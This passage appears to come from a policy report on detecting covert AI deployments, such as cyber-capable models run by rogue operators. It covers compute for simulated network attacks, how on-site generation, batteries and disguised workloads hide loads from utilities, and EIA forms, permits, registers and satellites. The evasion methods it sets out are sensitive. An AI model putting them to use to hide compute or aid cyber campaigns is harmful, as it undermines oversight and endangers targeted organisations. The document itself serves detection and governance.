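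Models have also become more capable for the same amount of text processed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and estimated the length of cyber tasks they could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. These gains don't translate directly into energy savings, because larger models use more electricity per token.

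Prices give another rough indication. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released five months later and performed about as well on short cyber tasks, cost $0.28. Prices include profit margins, so the saving in electricity could be much smaller than the 45-fold difference in price.

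Progress within each task is less even. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models used fewer output tokens on the cyber tasks they could solve, but that most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

The power needed for a given level of capability is therefore falling, but the best open-weight model at any given time doesn't necessarily need less power. Kimi K3's weights take up almost three times as much memory as Kimi K2.6's. Memory per chip has grown from 80 GB on the H100 to 288 GB on the B300, so the newer model still fits in one server. If an authority set a fixed cutoff in megawatts, sites below it could run more capable models every year.

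### Whether one rack is enough for a serious campaign

Whether a rack in a back room could support a serious cyber campaign depends on how many targets the operator has. Some doubt seems reasonable, since AI companies are building campuses that use gigawatts.

The computing needed to attack a single target depends mostly on how much work the attack involves. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

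One B300 server running Kimi K3 can process about 4.2 billion tokens a day, enough for 42 attempts at The Last Ones using the full 100 million tokens each. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts in the joint test, so the server might complete the simulated attack about four times a day. Each attempt would use about 13 kilowatt-hours with cooling, or a dollar or two of electricity. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, two H200 servers would run only about one attempt a day, which would still be enough for a patient operator with a few chosen targets.

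Real networks would be harder to attack. They may have active defenders, and computing power won't help an intruder they have already caught. A real campaign also involves choosing targets and getting into the network, which The Last Ones leaves out.

As AISI's simulated attacks showed, more computing helps against a single target, but with diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Moving from 20 kW to 200 kW and using all of it on the same target gives an operator a little over three doublings, and so only that many increases. The gains can continue at large token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on short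 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

More computing power can't fully make up for a weak model, however. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before the 100-million-token limit, apparently because the next steps were beyond its ability. A larger site running that model would mostly have produced more failed attempts.

Speeding up a single attack by adding chips can also be hard, because many steps depend on the result of the previous one. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's environment changes as it acts. Their comparison didn't include cyber tasks, but a network attack is a task of this kind. Making each agent faster helps more. In vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a method that drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them raised the speed for one user from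 118 to 370 tokens per second on sixteen GB300 chips.

The doubt about a single rack is more justified for campaigns against many targets. To use a billion tokens on each of 1,000 companies, one B300 server would need about eight months, a full GB300 rack about 20 days, and a 1 MW site a little over three days. Speed matters because defenders can share warnings and patch the flaws being used. A rule that covered only sites above 1 MW might therefore catch the operators best able to attack many companies quickly, but it would miss an operator who spent months on a single power company or hospital network.

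## What on-site power hides from utilities and grid operators

A utility bills for the electricity that crosses its meter, so a plant with its own generators can add several megawatts of computing without changing its bill. On-site power makes the most difference to detection for deployments of roughly one to a few tens of megawatts. A single server or rack inside a large plant would be hard to notice even if the grid supplied all its power.

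### How a bill can stay flat

The meter records only the net load, which is total use minus on-site generation. The factory in the earlier example uses 30 MW and generates 25 MW itself. If its operator installs computers that draw 5 MW including cooling, enough for more than 200 eight-chip servers, the load the utility records depends on where that 5 MW comes from.

| Situation | Total use | On-site generation | Net load | Billed in a 30-day month |
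|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the computers | 30 MW | 25 MW | 5 MW | 3,600 MWh |
| Grid supplies the computers | 35 MW | 25 MW | 10 MW | 7,200 MWh |
| Plant's generators supply them | 35 MW | 30 MW | 5 MW | 3,600 MWh |
| Islanded site | 35 MW | 35 MW | no meter | no bill |

The third row requires 5 MW of spare generating capacity. A plant without it could free up power by exporting less electricity or making less of its product, but both leave records (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). A generator outage can also reveal the extra load. If all the generators stop and the plant's grid connection is large enough, the plant will import 35 MW instead of the 30 MW its utility expected.

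Some sites will stay islanded permanently. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid, and forecasts that on-site power will supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. While a site is islanded, its utility has no readings to analyze. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that generating power off-grid is a relatively easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. Parshall's study, the most detailed attempt to find hidden computing in grid data, excludes off-grid power.

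### Steady loads and their look-alikes

When a utility does have readings, it can examine both the size of a load and how it varies over time. Training keeps thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months, so in hourly data it resembles a large, steady industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Power use for public inference varies with user demand. An operator running agents privately could keep the chips busy day and night, so its inference would look steady too.

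Engineers measure how steady electricity demand is with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is about 0.5 for a typical business that is busy by day and closed at night, and close to 1 for computers that run constantly. Parshall used it to look for 16 H100s, the largest number that Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would leave unmonitored. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kW, roughly as much as 20 American households.

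A load like that is unusual if it has its own meter. Parshall estimates that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. An authority could plausibly inspect buildings that stand out this much. But the sample is mostly university and public buildings, so it provides little evidence about industrial sites, where steady loads are normal.

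Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and telephone exchanges also run around the clock, and crypto mines resemble AI data centers even more closely. As of 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had identified 137 crypto mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten compare that count with a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both counts predate much of the AI building boom. Judging by these counts, looking for a steady 10 MW load would narrow a search to perhaps a few thousand sites, including smelters and similar plants.

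Koopmanschap and Barten see no electrical signature that would distinguish a 100 kW load, because it would fit among "millions" of mid-sized commercial customers. That number looks too high for the United States, where Parshall estimates that fewer than a million buildings average 25 kW or more. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't count how many of those customers have steady loads. Parshall's evidence is stronger for an ordinary commercial building with its own meter than for computers that share a meter with a much larger business.

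Parshall assumes that an added load would go unnoticed if the host's own load were at least five times as large, and estimates how many US sites are big enough:

| Added load | Approximate hardware | US sites large enough to mask it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 kW | 16 H100s | 235,000 |
| 3.3 MW | 2,048 H100s | fewer than 1,000 |
| 32 MW | 20,000 H100s | about 50 |

These estimates leave out data centers and crypto mines, which Parshall assumes their operators would have to declare under a treaty.

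Parshall is fairly optimistic about inspecting even the largest group, because the study is about training, and a covert training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each. Inspectors visiting fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen sites a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within two years. This is feasible, since the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

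An operator could run inference on a finished model at one site rather than 130. Inspectors would then have to visit 95% of the 235,000 possible hosts for the same chance of finding it. By Parshall's formula, that is about 112,000 visits a year for two years, nearly four times as many as the safety agency conducts. This assumes that inspectors never overlook the computers at a site they visit.

### Telling AI from other work

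Faster measurements can show what kind of computing a site is doing, but the best results come from sensors very close to the chips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by a single H200 chip ten million times a second. They recorded 17 open-weight language models and 25 other kinds of work, and could tell training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy. This method comes closest to what an authority would need because it separates inference from ordinary computing, but it requires someone to put a probe inside the server.

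*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used a chip's own sensors, read once a second, to detect AI training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, report that this method identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest workloads when the researchers disguised them. The researchers also measured a desktop computer's power use with an external meter. The computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its graphics chip reported during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts more during some disguised runs, because the disguises kept its main processor busy. An external meter can therefore help detect some disguised workloads that the chip's sensors miss.

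There is less evidence on telling AI from crypto mining. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), one Nvidia L40S card drew about 349 watts while training and 87 watts while running a program that stood in for mining. That difference would help little at a site's meter, because four cards running the mining stand-in draw about as much as one card training. Bitcoin mines also use different chips, which the experiment didn't include.

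Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from a whole facility's power meter. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, and the researchers' software tracks it. In tests on simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The method needs at least two readings a second, but a utility meter typically records one average every 15 minutes.

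The method has weaknesses even with a fast enough meter. Other work that repeats at a similar rate, including some kinds of inference, can cause a false detection. Batteries between the computers and the meter can smooth out the rhythm, and an operator may have installed them for ordinary reasons, such as protecting the power supply from sudden swings. Inspectors could place a second meter between the batteries and the computers, but they would need access to the site.

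The larger difficulty in finding a cyber-capable deployment is that it may do only inference, which Kimpson and colleagues treat as the innocent alternative to training. In Parshall's simulations of different loads, neither inference nor a crypto mine produced a steady rhythm, so the absence of one would fit a hacking model, a customer-service model or a mine equally well.

When a training job's power use has a rhythm, on-site generation doesn't always hide it. Parshall added the recorded power use of training jobs on 16 chips to readings from a transformer at Caltech. The transformer serves buildings that draw about 1.7 MW, but the campus generates 0.7 MW of that itself, so the meter records net load, as it would at a factory with its own generators. Commercial power lines carry electricity on three wires. The software found the rhythm in every hour tested when all the chips' load was on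 one wire, but mostly missed it when the load was spread evenly across the three. The training load was added only to the data, so the campus generators could not respond to it. A plant whose generators or batteries follow its load closely would pass less of the rhythm on to the grid.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power draw does so "only weakly on its own." In its worst case, a power reading left room for at least 0.41 of a machine's worth of hidden work. Knowing more about the machine's settings and permitted tasks lowered that figure to about 0.06, but a utility would not normally have that information. Scher and Thiergart also expect classification by power use to be difficult when a government is trying to deceive inspectors.

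### How long a small load takes to stand out

An authority might hope to find a small steady load by watching a plant for long enough. Suppose a plant's average load varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 MW, each day is independent of the last, and the authority knows the plant's normal average exactly. The uncertainty in an average over *n* days, called the standard error, is then 10 MW ÷ √*n*. If the authority waits until the extra load equals three standard errors, the time it needs is:

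days needed = (3 × 10 MW ÷ extra load)²

An extra 10 MW takes 9 days to detect, and an extra 1 MW takes 900 days, or about two and a half years. The 27 kW that two H100 servers draw with cooling would take about 3,400 years.

Even these times are optimistic. After 9 days the expected excess just reaches the threshold, so the measured excess would fall below it by chance half the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the authority would need about 18 days for 10 MW and about five years for 1 MW.

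A bigger problem is that the estimates of 9 and 900 days assume each day is independent of the last. A busy day at a plant usually follows another busy day, because orders, weather and maintenance last more than a day. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.8, it takes about nine days of data to get as much information as one independent day would provide. The 9 days then become 81, and the 900 days become 22 years.

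The authority also won't know the plant's normal load exactly. If it has to estimate this from earlier readings, it needs twice as many days of readings after the computers arrive, and the same number from before. Over several years, a new pump or a change of product could easily alter the average load by 1 MW. More readings would then make the authority more certain that the load had changed, but wouldn't help it find out why.

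Parshall's tests on real readings show that assuming a stable background can lead to many false alarms. With a stable background, a standard statistical test at a laboratory in Berkeley would have raised false alarms in about 0.12 of 120 hours. It raised them in 37 to 110 of those hours, depending on the settings, because the ordinary load kept changing. Thresholds based on each site's own history worked better, but even one false alarm a day on each of the roughly 200,000 local power lines in the United States would mean six million a month.

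Parshall did somewhat better with a simpler test, which flagged any meter whose monthly energy use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. The test missed 17% to 26% of cases in which the host's own load was one to five times that of the added computers. It also flagged 17 of 804 meters where Parshall had added no computers.

Sudden changes are easier to spot than small differences in an average. At the Caltech transformer, a 26 kW load switching on at night would be seven or eight times the usual variation, but by day ordinary equipment regularly causes bigger jumps. At the campus's main supply, which carries about five times as much power, Parshall could not detect the same load switching on when it was spread evenly across the wires.

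All these methods work only if the extra load reaches the meter. In the flat-bill example, the generators supply all of it, so the average net load doesn't change and more days of data wouldn't help detect it.

### How much on-site power adds to the difficulty

On-site power hides computers from a utility only if the utility would have noticed them on grid power. A utility would probably notice a large data center, and Parshall's results suggest it may also notice a small one with its own meter. It is much less likely to notice a rack inside a large plant. A GB300 rack with cooling needs about 220 kW, so if the plant's load varies by 10 MW from day to day, the variation is about 45 times the rack's demand. Moving the rack from the grid to the plant's generators would hide almost nothing that the utility could have seen.

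The claim also assumes that utilities look for hidden loads. They do find loads this small, but mostly because someone is stealing electricity. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility BC Hydro introduced smart meters and later compared readings from about 9,000 points on its network with those from customers' meters. It reported that theft fell by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20 to 40 kW, about the same as two H100 servers.

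That comparison finds electricity that no customer's meter recorded. If computers draw grid power through a plant's meter, the plant pays for it and the readings still match. Parshall expects that utilities would find a paying customer's computers only if a regulator asked them to look. Such a search would raise privacy questions, although US law protects commercial customers' records less than households'.

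On-site generation keeps a load out of the utility's records if the generators cover all of it, but other signs could still reveal the site. Generators burn fuel, give off heat and often need permits. At a small deployment, a new generator might attract more attention than the computers, which could have run unnoticed on grid power. A gigawatt campus needs a power plant that is hard to miss.

On-site power therefore helps most to conceal mid-sized deployments, especially at plants that already have spare generators. In the example, 5 MW of computing would double the factory's grid purchases, and its utility would probably notice. If spare on-site generators powered the computing instead, grid purchases would stay the same and the site would not need a new power plant. The advantage shrinks again at around 30 MW, because only about 50 industrial sites in the United States are large enough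 to mask that much demand. About half of those sites generate their own power, so an authority could check each of them by comparing the fuel it burned with the electricity and goods it produced.

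## What energy reporting and permits would reveal

An authority needs filed records to compare the fuel a plant burns with what it produces. Large power plants leave many records in energy surveys, air permits and gas contracts. Sites of a few megawatts leave fewer, and a single server normally leaves none. As of December 2026, no federal form in force requires every large US data center to report its computing capacity. Energy agencies also don't ask which AI model a site runs, and nothing they have published about their new forms suggests they will.

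### A national survey of data centers

On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey, Form EIA-872, would cover every US data center with an IT capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 to file and plans to start in 2027 by collecting 2026 data. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the White House budget office still has to approve the form.

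The threshold depends on the computers, not their power source, so the survey would include islanded data centers. It would also include a clearly separated part of a building, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A large enough server hall inside a refinery would therefore count. The survey would exclude a site just under 1 MW, which could hold six GB300 racks.

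EIA has not yet published the questions for Form 872, but its pilot surveys suggest what they may cover. In March 2026, EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on the energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling of at least one site. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the pilots would also collect information on behind-the-meter generation. If Form 872 keeps these topics, it will be the only federal energy form that covers both a site's generators and its computers.

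The pilots were voluntary. EIA told Senator Warren that it planned to make the national survey mandatory, but Voltgrid News points out that the November notice doesn't settle whether it will be. EIA probably has the legal power to require responses. A letter from Warren's office cites a 1974 law that lets the agency demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". A 100 MW data center clearly qualifies, but a small business with one 16 kW server probably doesn't, so a much lower reporting threshold might need a new law.

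EIA has good reason to move carefully. In early 2024 it used an emergency procedure to order crypto miners to report their electricity use. Miners sued within weeks, and EIA agreed to drop the survey and destroy the answers it had received.

Even a mandatory survey would have trouble finding a hidden site, because EIA can't send the form to a data center it doesn't know exists. The operator would have to come forward. Most lawful companies would probably do so to avoid a penalty, but someone running a stolen model would not. The survey would also be slow, since a deployment that started in January 2027 would first appear in answers filed in 2028.

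### Who may see the answers

A security agency could not use Form 872 to look for a particular site. EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which allows only statistical uses of data that an agency has promised to keep confidential. The law prohibits using the data for regulation, law enforcement or any other purpose that affects an identifiable respondent. An official who knowingly discloses a company's answers can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

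EIA could therefore publish the total amount of computing in Texas powered by on-site generators, but it could not give the FBI the address of any such site. A security agency could still use the totals to check whether its own list of sites was complete. If EIA reported 3 GW of behind-the-meter computing in a state and the security agency could account for only 2 GW, its list would be missing sites. Rounding would hide a discrepancy of a few megawatts, and EIA would withhold any total that covered so few sites that readers could identify one.

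Congress could change this. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it let the attorney general seek a court order for confidential education survey data in terrorism investigations. A similar exception for Form 872 would give investigators a useful list, but it would also give companies more reason to answer vaguely. EIA needs accurate answers to measure electricity demand, the survey's main purpose, so the exception could damage the survey without revealing many hidden sites.

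### Forms about generators

EIA's older power plant surveys have fewer restrictions. Form 860 is its annual census of generators, and EIA tells companies that file it that other federal agencies may obtain their answers and use them for law enforcement. EIA also publishes most of the answers plant by plant. The form is mandatory for plants with at least 1 MW of generating capacity and covers their location, owner, fuel and equipment. The companion Form 923 covers the fuel each plant burned and the electricity it produced. Industrial plants also report how much of that electricity they used themselves and how much they sold.

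Form 923 could show the extra generation at the factory whose electricity bill stayed flat. Before the computers arrived, its generators averaged 25 MW, or 219,000 MWh a year. Supplying another 5 MW would raise that to 262,800 MWh. The factory would use all of it on site, so the utility's meter would show no change, but the filing would show a 20% increase in generation and fuel. A new furnace or a busy year could have the same effect, so the filing could help an authority choose which plants to ask about but would not prove that one had computers.

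The instructions for both forms have long limited them to plants that can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it, which leaves out some islanded plants. Under that rule, the surveys would not cover Meta's 813 generators in El Paso during their five years without a grid connection, even though their combined capacity is far above 1 MW. EIA (2025) proposed changes to its ten electric power surveys in August 2025, so the current instructions may treat such plants differently.

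EIA has also acknowledged that Form 860 often misses backup generators or records them inconsistently, in a memo quoted in *Comments of the Attorneys General*, a May 2026 letter from ten states and the District of Columbia (State Attorneys General, 2026). EIA therefore created Form 860S to collect lists of permitted generators from state and local air regulators. The budget office approved the form in February, one day after EIA applied, but only for six months. EIA then proposed a three-year extension.

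The attorneys general objected that the 1974 law applies to "persons" who own or operate facilities, a term they argue does not include states. They also wanted EIA to get the information from the generators' owners. The dispute matters for detection because air permits are scattered across dozens of agencies. Form 860S would bring many of them into one federal list, though the list would not show what the generators power.

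In May 2026, EIA also proposed an Annual Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-847 (EIA, 2026). Its predecessor ran every four years and sampled manufacturers, which is enough to estimate an industry's energy use but leaves out most individual plants.

### Registers of large loads

Grid authorities are starting to keep lists of very large customers. The federal Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed in early December 2026, may produce one. According to 商傳媒, it requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an annual survey of utilities and other electricity sellers. If those companies also answer the new questions, the form will reveal little about islanded sites, which buy no electricity from them. A site with its own generators could also look small in a utility's answer unless EIA asks for total use as well as net load.

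The same law may reduce what other records reveal. Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, argue that the law makes it easier to connect behind-the-meter generators to gas pipelines and removes chances for the public to comment on where data centers go. Public comment can help detection, though it isn't a security measure, because the reviews behind it produce documents and neighbors often notice things that officials miss. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, describes a follow-up bill that would exempt some data centers from paying for grid upgrades. That exemption would not change the reporting rule.

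PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, is creating its own register. It has no queue for new loads and relies on utilities to tell it about them (PJM, 2026). In July it proposed listing new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, recording their location, service area and whether they have their own power supply (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the wider plan on October 9. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) attributes this partly to FERC's view that PJM's rules for cutting off large customers intruded on state powers. FERC did not reject the register, according to 商傳媒.

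A 50 MW threshold suits an organization that has to keep a regional grid stable. Including cooling, each GB300 rack adds about 220 kW to a site's peak demand, so the register leaves out any site with fewer than about 230 of these racks.

New reliability standards have a similar focus. When PJM (2026) proposed new requirements for data centers and crypto mines, it described how nearly 4,000 MW of data centers in northern Virginia suddenly left the grid on July 22, 2026, and switched to their backup generators. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grid, sent separate proposals to FERC. The threshold in NERC's proposal is 50 MW for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to 商傳媒. Operators would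 have to identify their sites as computing loads, which is useful, but sites that large are already hard to miss.

Rules on how grid operators charge customers may reveal more about sites with their own generators. PJM has let some customers subtract their own generation from their load when it calculates what they owe. In June 2026, FERC (2026) accepted changes to these netting rules. A grid operator that charges customers for their total use has to measure it, so tighter limits on netting could expose loads that a net meter misses. They would not affect customers with no grid connection.

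### Air permits and the xAI dispute

An air permit is often the most detailed public record of an on-site power plant. Applications usually list each engine or turbine, its size and fuel, the hours it may run and the pollution it may emit. They often name the owner too, although that may be a little-known subsidiary. State and local agencies issue most permits and set their own rules for small generators.

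A rough calculation shows where federal rules for major polluters begin to apply. New gas engines of this size may emit up to 1 gram of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour. A 1 MW engine has about 1,341 horsepower, so if it ran all year at that limit it would emit:

1,341 × 8,760 hours × 1 gram ≈ 11.7 million grams, or about 13 US tons

The usual threshold for a major source is 100 tons a year, which about 8 MW of such engines would reach. The threshold is lower where air quality is already poor, and cleaner engines could have more capacity before reaching it. Many states require a simpler permit for generators well below this size. Few states would pay much attention to a 100 kW generator, and solar panels don't need an air permit.

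xAI's data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, show how a power plant can run before it has a permit. In 2024 xAI turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into Colossus 1 and brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines with 247 MW of capacity. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then photographed the site from the air and counted 35. The county issued a permit for 15 in July 2025, about a year after the first turbines started.

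xAI used a similar exemption in Southaven, where turbines for Colossus 2 ran while the company sought a permit for 41 of them. Environmental groups argued that federal law had never allowed the exemption for machines this large. The US Environmental Protection Agency largely agreed in a January 2026 rule on new turbines. Mississippi approved the permit in March, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the period without one.

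The public could learn a good deal about the turbines from the permit applications, including how many xAI intended to keep. But for months anyone who relied on the Memphis application would have missed more than half of the machines on site, even though xAI had announced the data center and local residents were objecting to it. A less prominent site might have attracted no aerial survey. The applications also contained nothing useful about the models inside the data center, which people knew about because xAI advertised them.

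An existing industrial plant may not need a new permit. If its current permit allows its turbines to run at full power and they normally run at 80%, the operator can increase their output without applying for anything. Annual emissions and fuel reports should show the increase, but an official would have to compare one year with the next to notice it.

### Gas and building records

A gas supplier can notice extra on-site generation that an electric utility misses. A 1 MW generator that is 40% efficient burns about 200,000 cubic feet of gas a day, roughly as much as a thousand homes. The factory's extra 5 MW would add about a million cubic feet a day to the five million its generators already burn. If the plant also uses gas in boilers or furnaces, the percentage increase would be smaller. A 100 kW load would add less than 1%.

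Gas companies keep customers' bills private, and investigators would normally need legal authority to get them. Large sites with their own connection to an interstate pipeline are more visible, because federal rules require the pipeline's operator to post daily the amount of gas scheduled at each delivery point. Anyone can compare those amounts with the known needs of a factory or power plant. A former crypto mine at a gas field is harder to monitor, since the gas may go straight from the well to the generator. State oil and gas regulators may have production records for the well, but states vary in how precisely they account for gas burned on site.

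Building permits help most with new construction. A developer may need approval for a building, electrical work, cooling, fuel tanks or batteries, and a large cooling system is hard to explain at a warehouse. But a company that puts two racks in an existing control building might need only a routine electrical permit, or none. Thousands of local offices hold these records, and some rural counties in Texas issue no ordinary building permits. Developers also apply under project names and subsidiaries for commercial reasons, so a strange company name is weak evidence of deception.

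A generator that runs while connected to the grid usually also needs the utility's approval, even if it never exports power. The utility then has a record of the generator's size, but no particular reason to ask what new equipment the generator powers.

### The European rule

The European Union already has a mandatory reporting system of the kind EIA is considering. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, data centers with at least 500 kW of IT capacity must report each year on their location, IT capacity, energy and water use, waste heat, and measures of server and storage capacity. That threshold is half of EIA's and equals the power draw of about three GB300 racks. Germany set a lower threshold of 300 kW in its own 2023 law.

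European officials receive site-level information, but the public database contains only national and EU totals. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, so it leaves out many state programs. Operators report server capacity as ordinary computing performance, which doesn't identify AI accelerators. A filing might show an official that a chemical plant has 2 MW of servers, but the official would have to ask whether the servers run accounting software or a hacking model.

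### What each record would catch

The table below assumes a site that powers new computers with its own gas generators and follows the rules. The sizes are IT capacity. "Yes" means a record should exist, whether or not anyone looks at it.

| Record | Status, December 2026 | 100 kW | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | If islanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 872: data centers | Proposed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
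| Forms 860 and 923: generators | In force | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, on the long-standing wording |
| Form 861: computing sites | Required by new law | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |
| PJM register | Approved | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Continental reliability standard | Proposed | No | No | No | Yes, at 100 kilovolts or more | No |
| Air permit for new generators | In force | Rarely | Depends on state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
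| Gas supplier's records | Held privately | Hard to notice | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Only with piped gas |
| EU data center report | In force in the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table lists almost no useful records for a 100 kW site, although that is enough power for six B300 servers. At 10 MW, several records should exist, but in the United States only the proposed Form 872 would clearly identify the load as computing, and EIA couldn't share that information with investigators. Records for a 100 MW site are much better, but an authority would hardly need them to find it.

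### Lower thresholds and a register of sites

Some lawmakers want to collect more data. The Clean Cloud Act, as summarized by congress.wiki, would require data centers and crypto mines with more than 100 kW of computing equipment to report annually to EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would also require reporting. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first.

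Other proposals could make sites less visible. Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* describes the DATA Act, which would let manufacturers run on power systems with no grid connection. Its supporters want to protect households from higher bills. If it worked as they hope, grid operators would have records on a smaller share of industrial computing.

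Paperwork costs are a weak objection to a 100 kW threshold. EIA estimates that Form 872 would take its 1,400 filers a total of 12,200 hours and cost them $1.16 million, or about $830 each. Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate allows for up to 30,000 data centers above 100 kW worldwide. Even if all of them filed the same form, the total cost would be about $25 million a year, far less than a single large AI campus spends on power. The number of sites has grown since 2023, and checking the answers would cost extra, but the total would still be manageable.

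A power threshold low enough to include a single AI server would produce a register mostly of sites with no security interest. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a California bill that defines a data center as a room with more than 10 kW of computing equipment and more than 20 watts per square foot. One B300 server would make any room smaller than 800 square feet a data center under that definition. Many hospitals, universities and offices would also qualify because of their ordinary servers. A threshold based on AI accelerators would produce a shorter list, and the chips' sellers could help check it.

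Companies have a stronger objection based on trade secrecy, because a site's power use and server capacity can show competitors how quickly a company is expanding and how efficiently it operates. EIA and the EU deal with this by publishing only totals. A security register could also keep its entries confidential, but investigators would need to see them, so it couldn't rely on the same statistical law.

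A leaked register could do more damage than a leaked energy survey because it might show where valuable chips are, which power supplies they depend on and which sites are least protected. Thieves could use it to steal hardware or weights, and a hostile state could use it to plan sabotage. An authority could reduce the harm by recording only a site's location, approximate capacity and a contact, and leaving technical details with the operator until an investigator needed them.

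Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the register would add. The most worrying operators wouldn't sign up, so few entries would lead directly to a hidden deployment. The register would mainly help investigators rule out sites that honest operators had declared. An investigator who found a 10 MW generator with no obvious purpose could check in minutes whether it belonged to a declared data center. But there would be little to check the register against without comparable records on generators, and the main federal survey of generators omits islanded plants.

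As a smaller first step toward addressing that gap, EIA could extend Forms 860 and 923 to islanded plants and ask every plant how much of its electricity goes to computers. Companies already file these forms, and other agencies may already use the answers. The new question would not help detect a single rack, which is too small for any plant to account for separately, and an operator could lie. But a false answer would have to match other organizations' records of the plant's fuel purchases, emissions and electricity sales.

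## What satellites and other outside sensors can detect

Satellite images give an authority evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's filings. Analysts can use them to recognize a large data center, estimate its power use and often tell whether it is running. The published evidence is good for purpose-built sites above about 10 MW and limited below that. There appears to be no published test of these methods at a working refinery or factory, where the cooling towers and turbines predate any computers.

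### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, the most detailed public tracker, covered 75 large sites in August 2026. Epoch AI recognizes an AI data center by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed beside the building or on its roof. The generators stand in a row along one side of the building. A substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power, looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables, although in China it may be inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

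Cooling equipment is the best clue to a site's power use, because it must be large enough to remove the computers' heat. Epoch AI often has little other information about a site's power, one of its researchers says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

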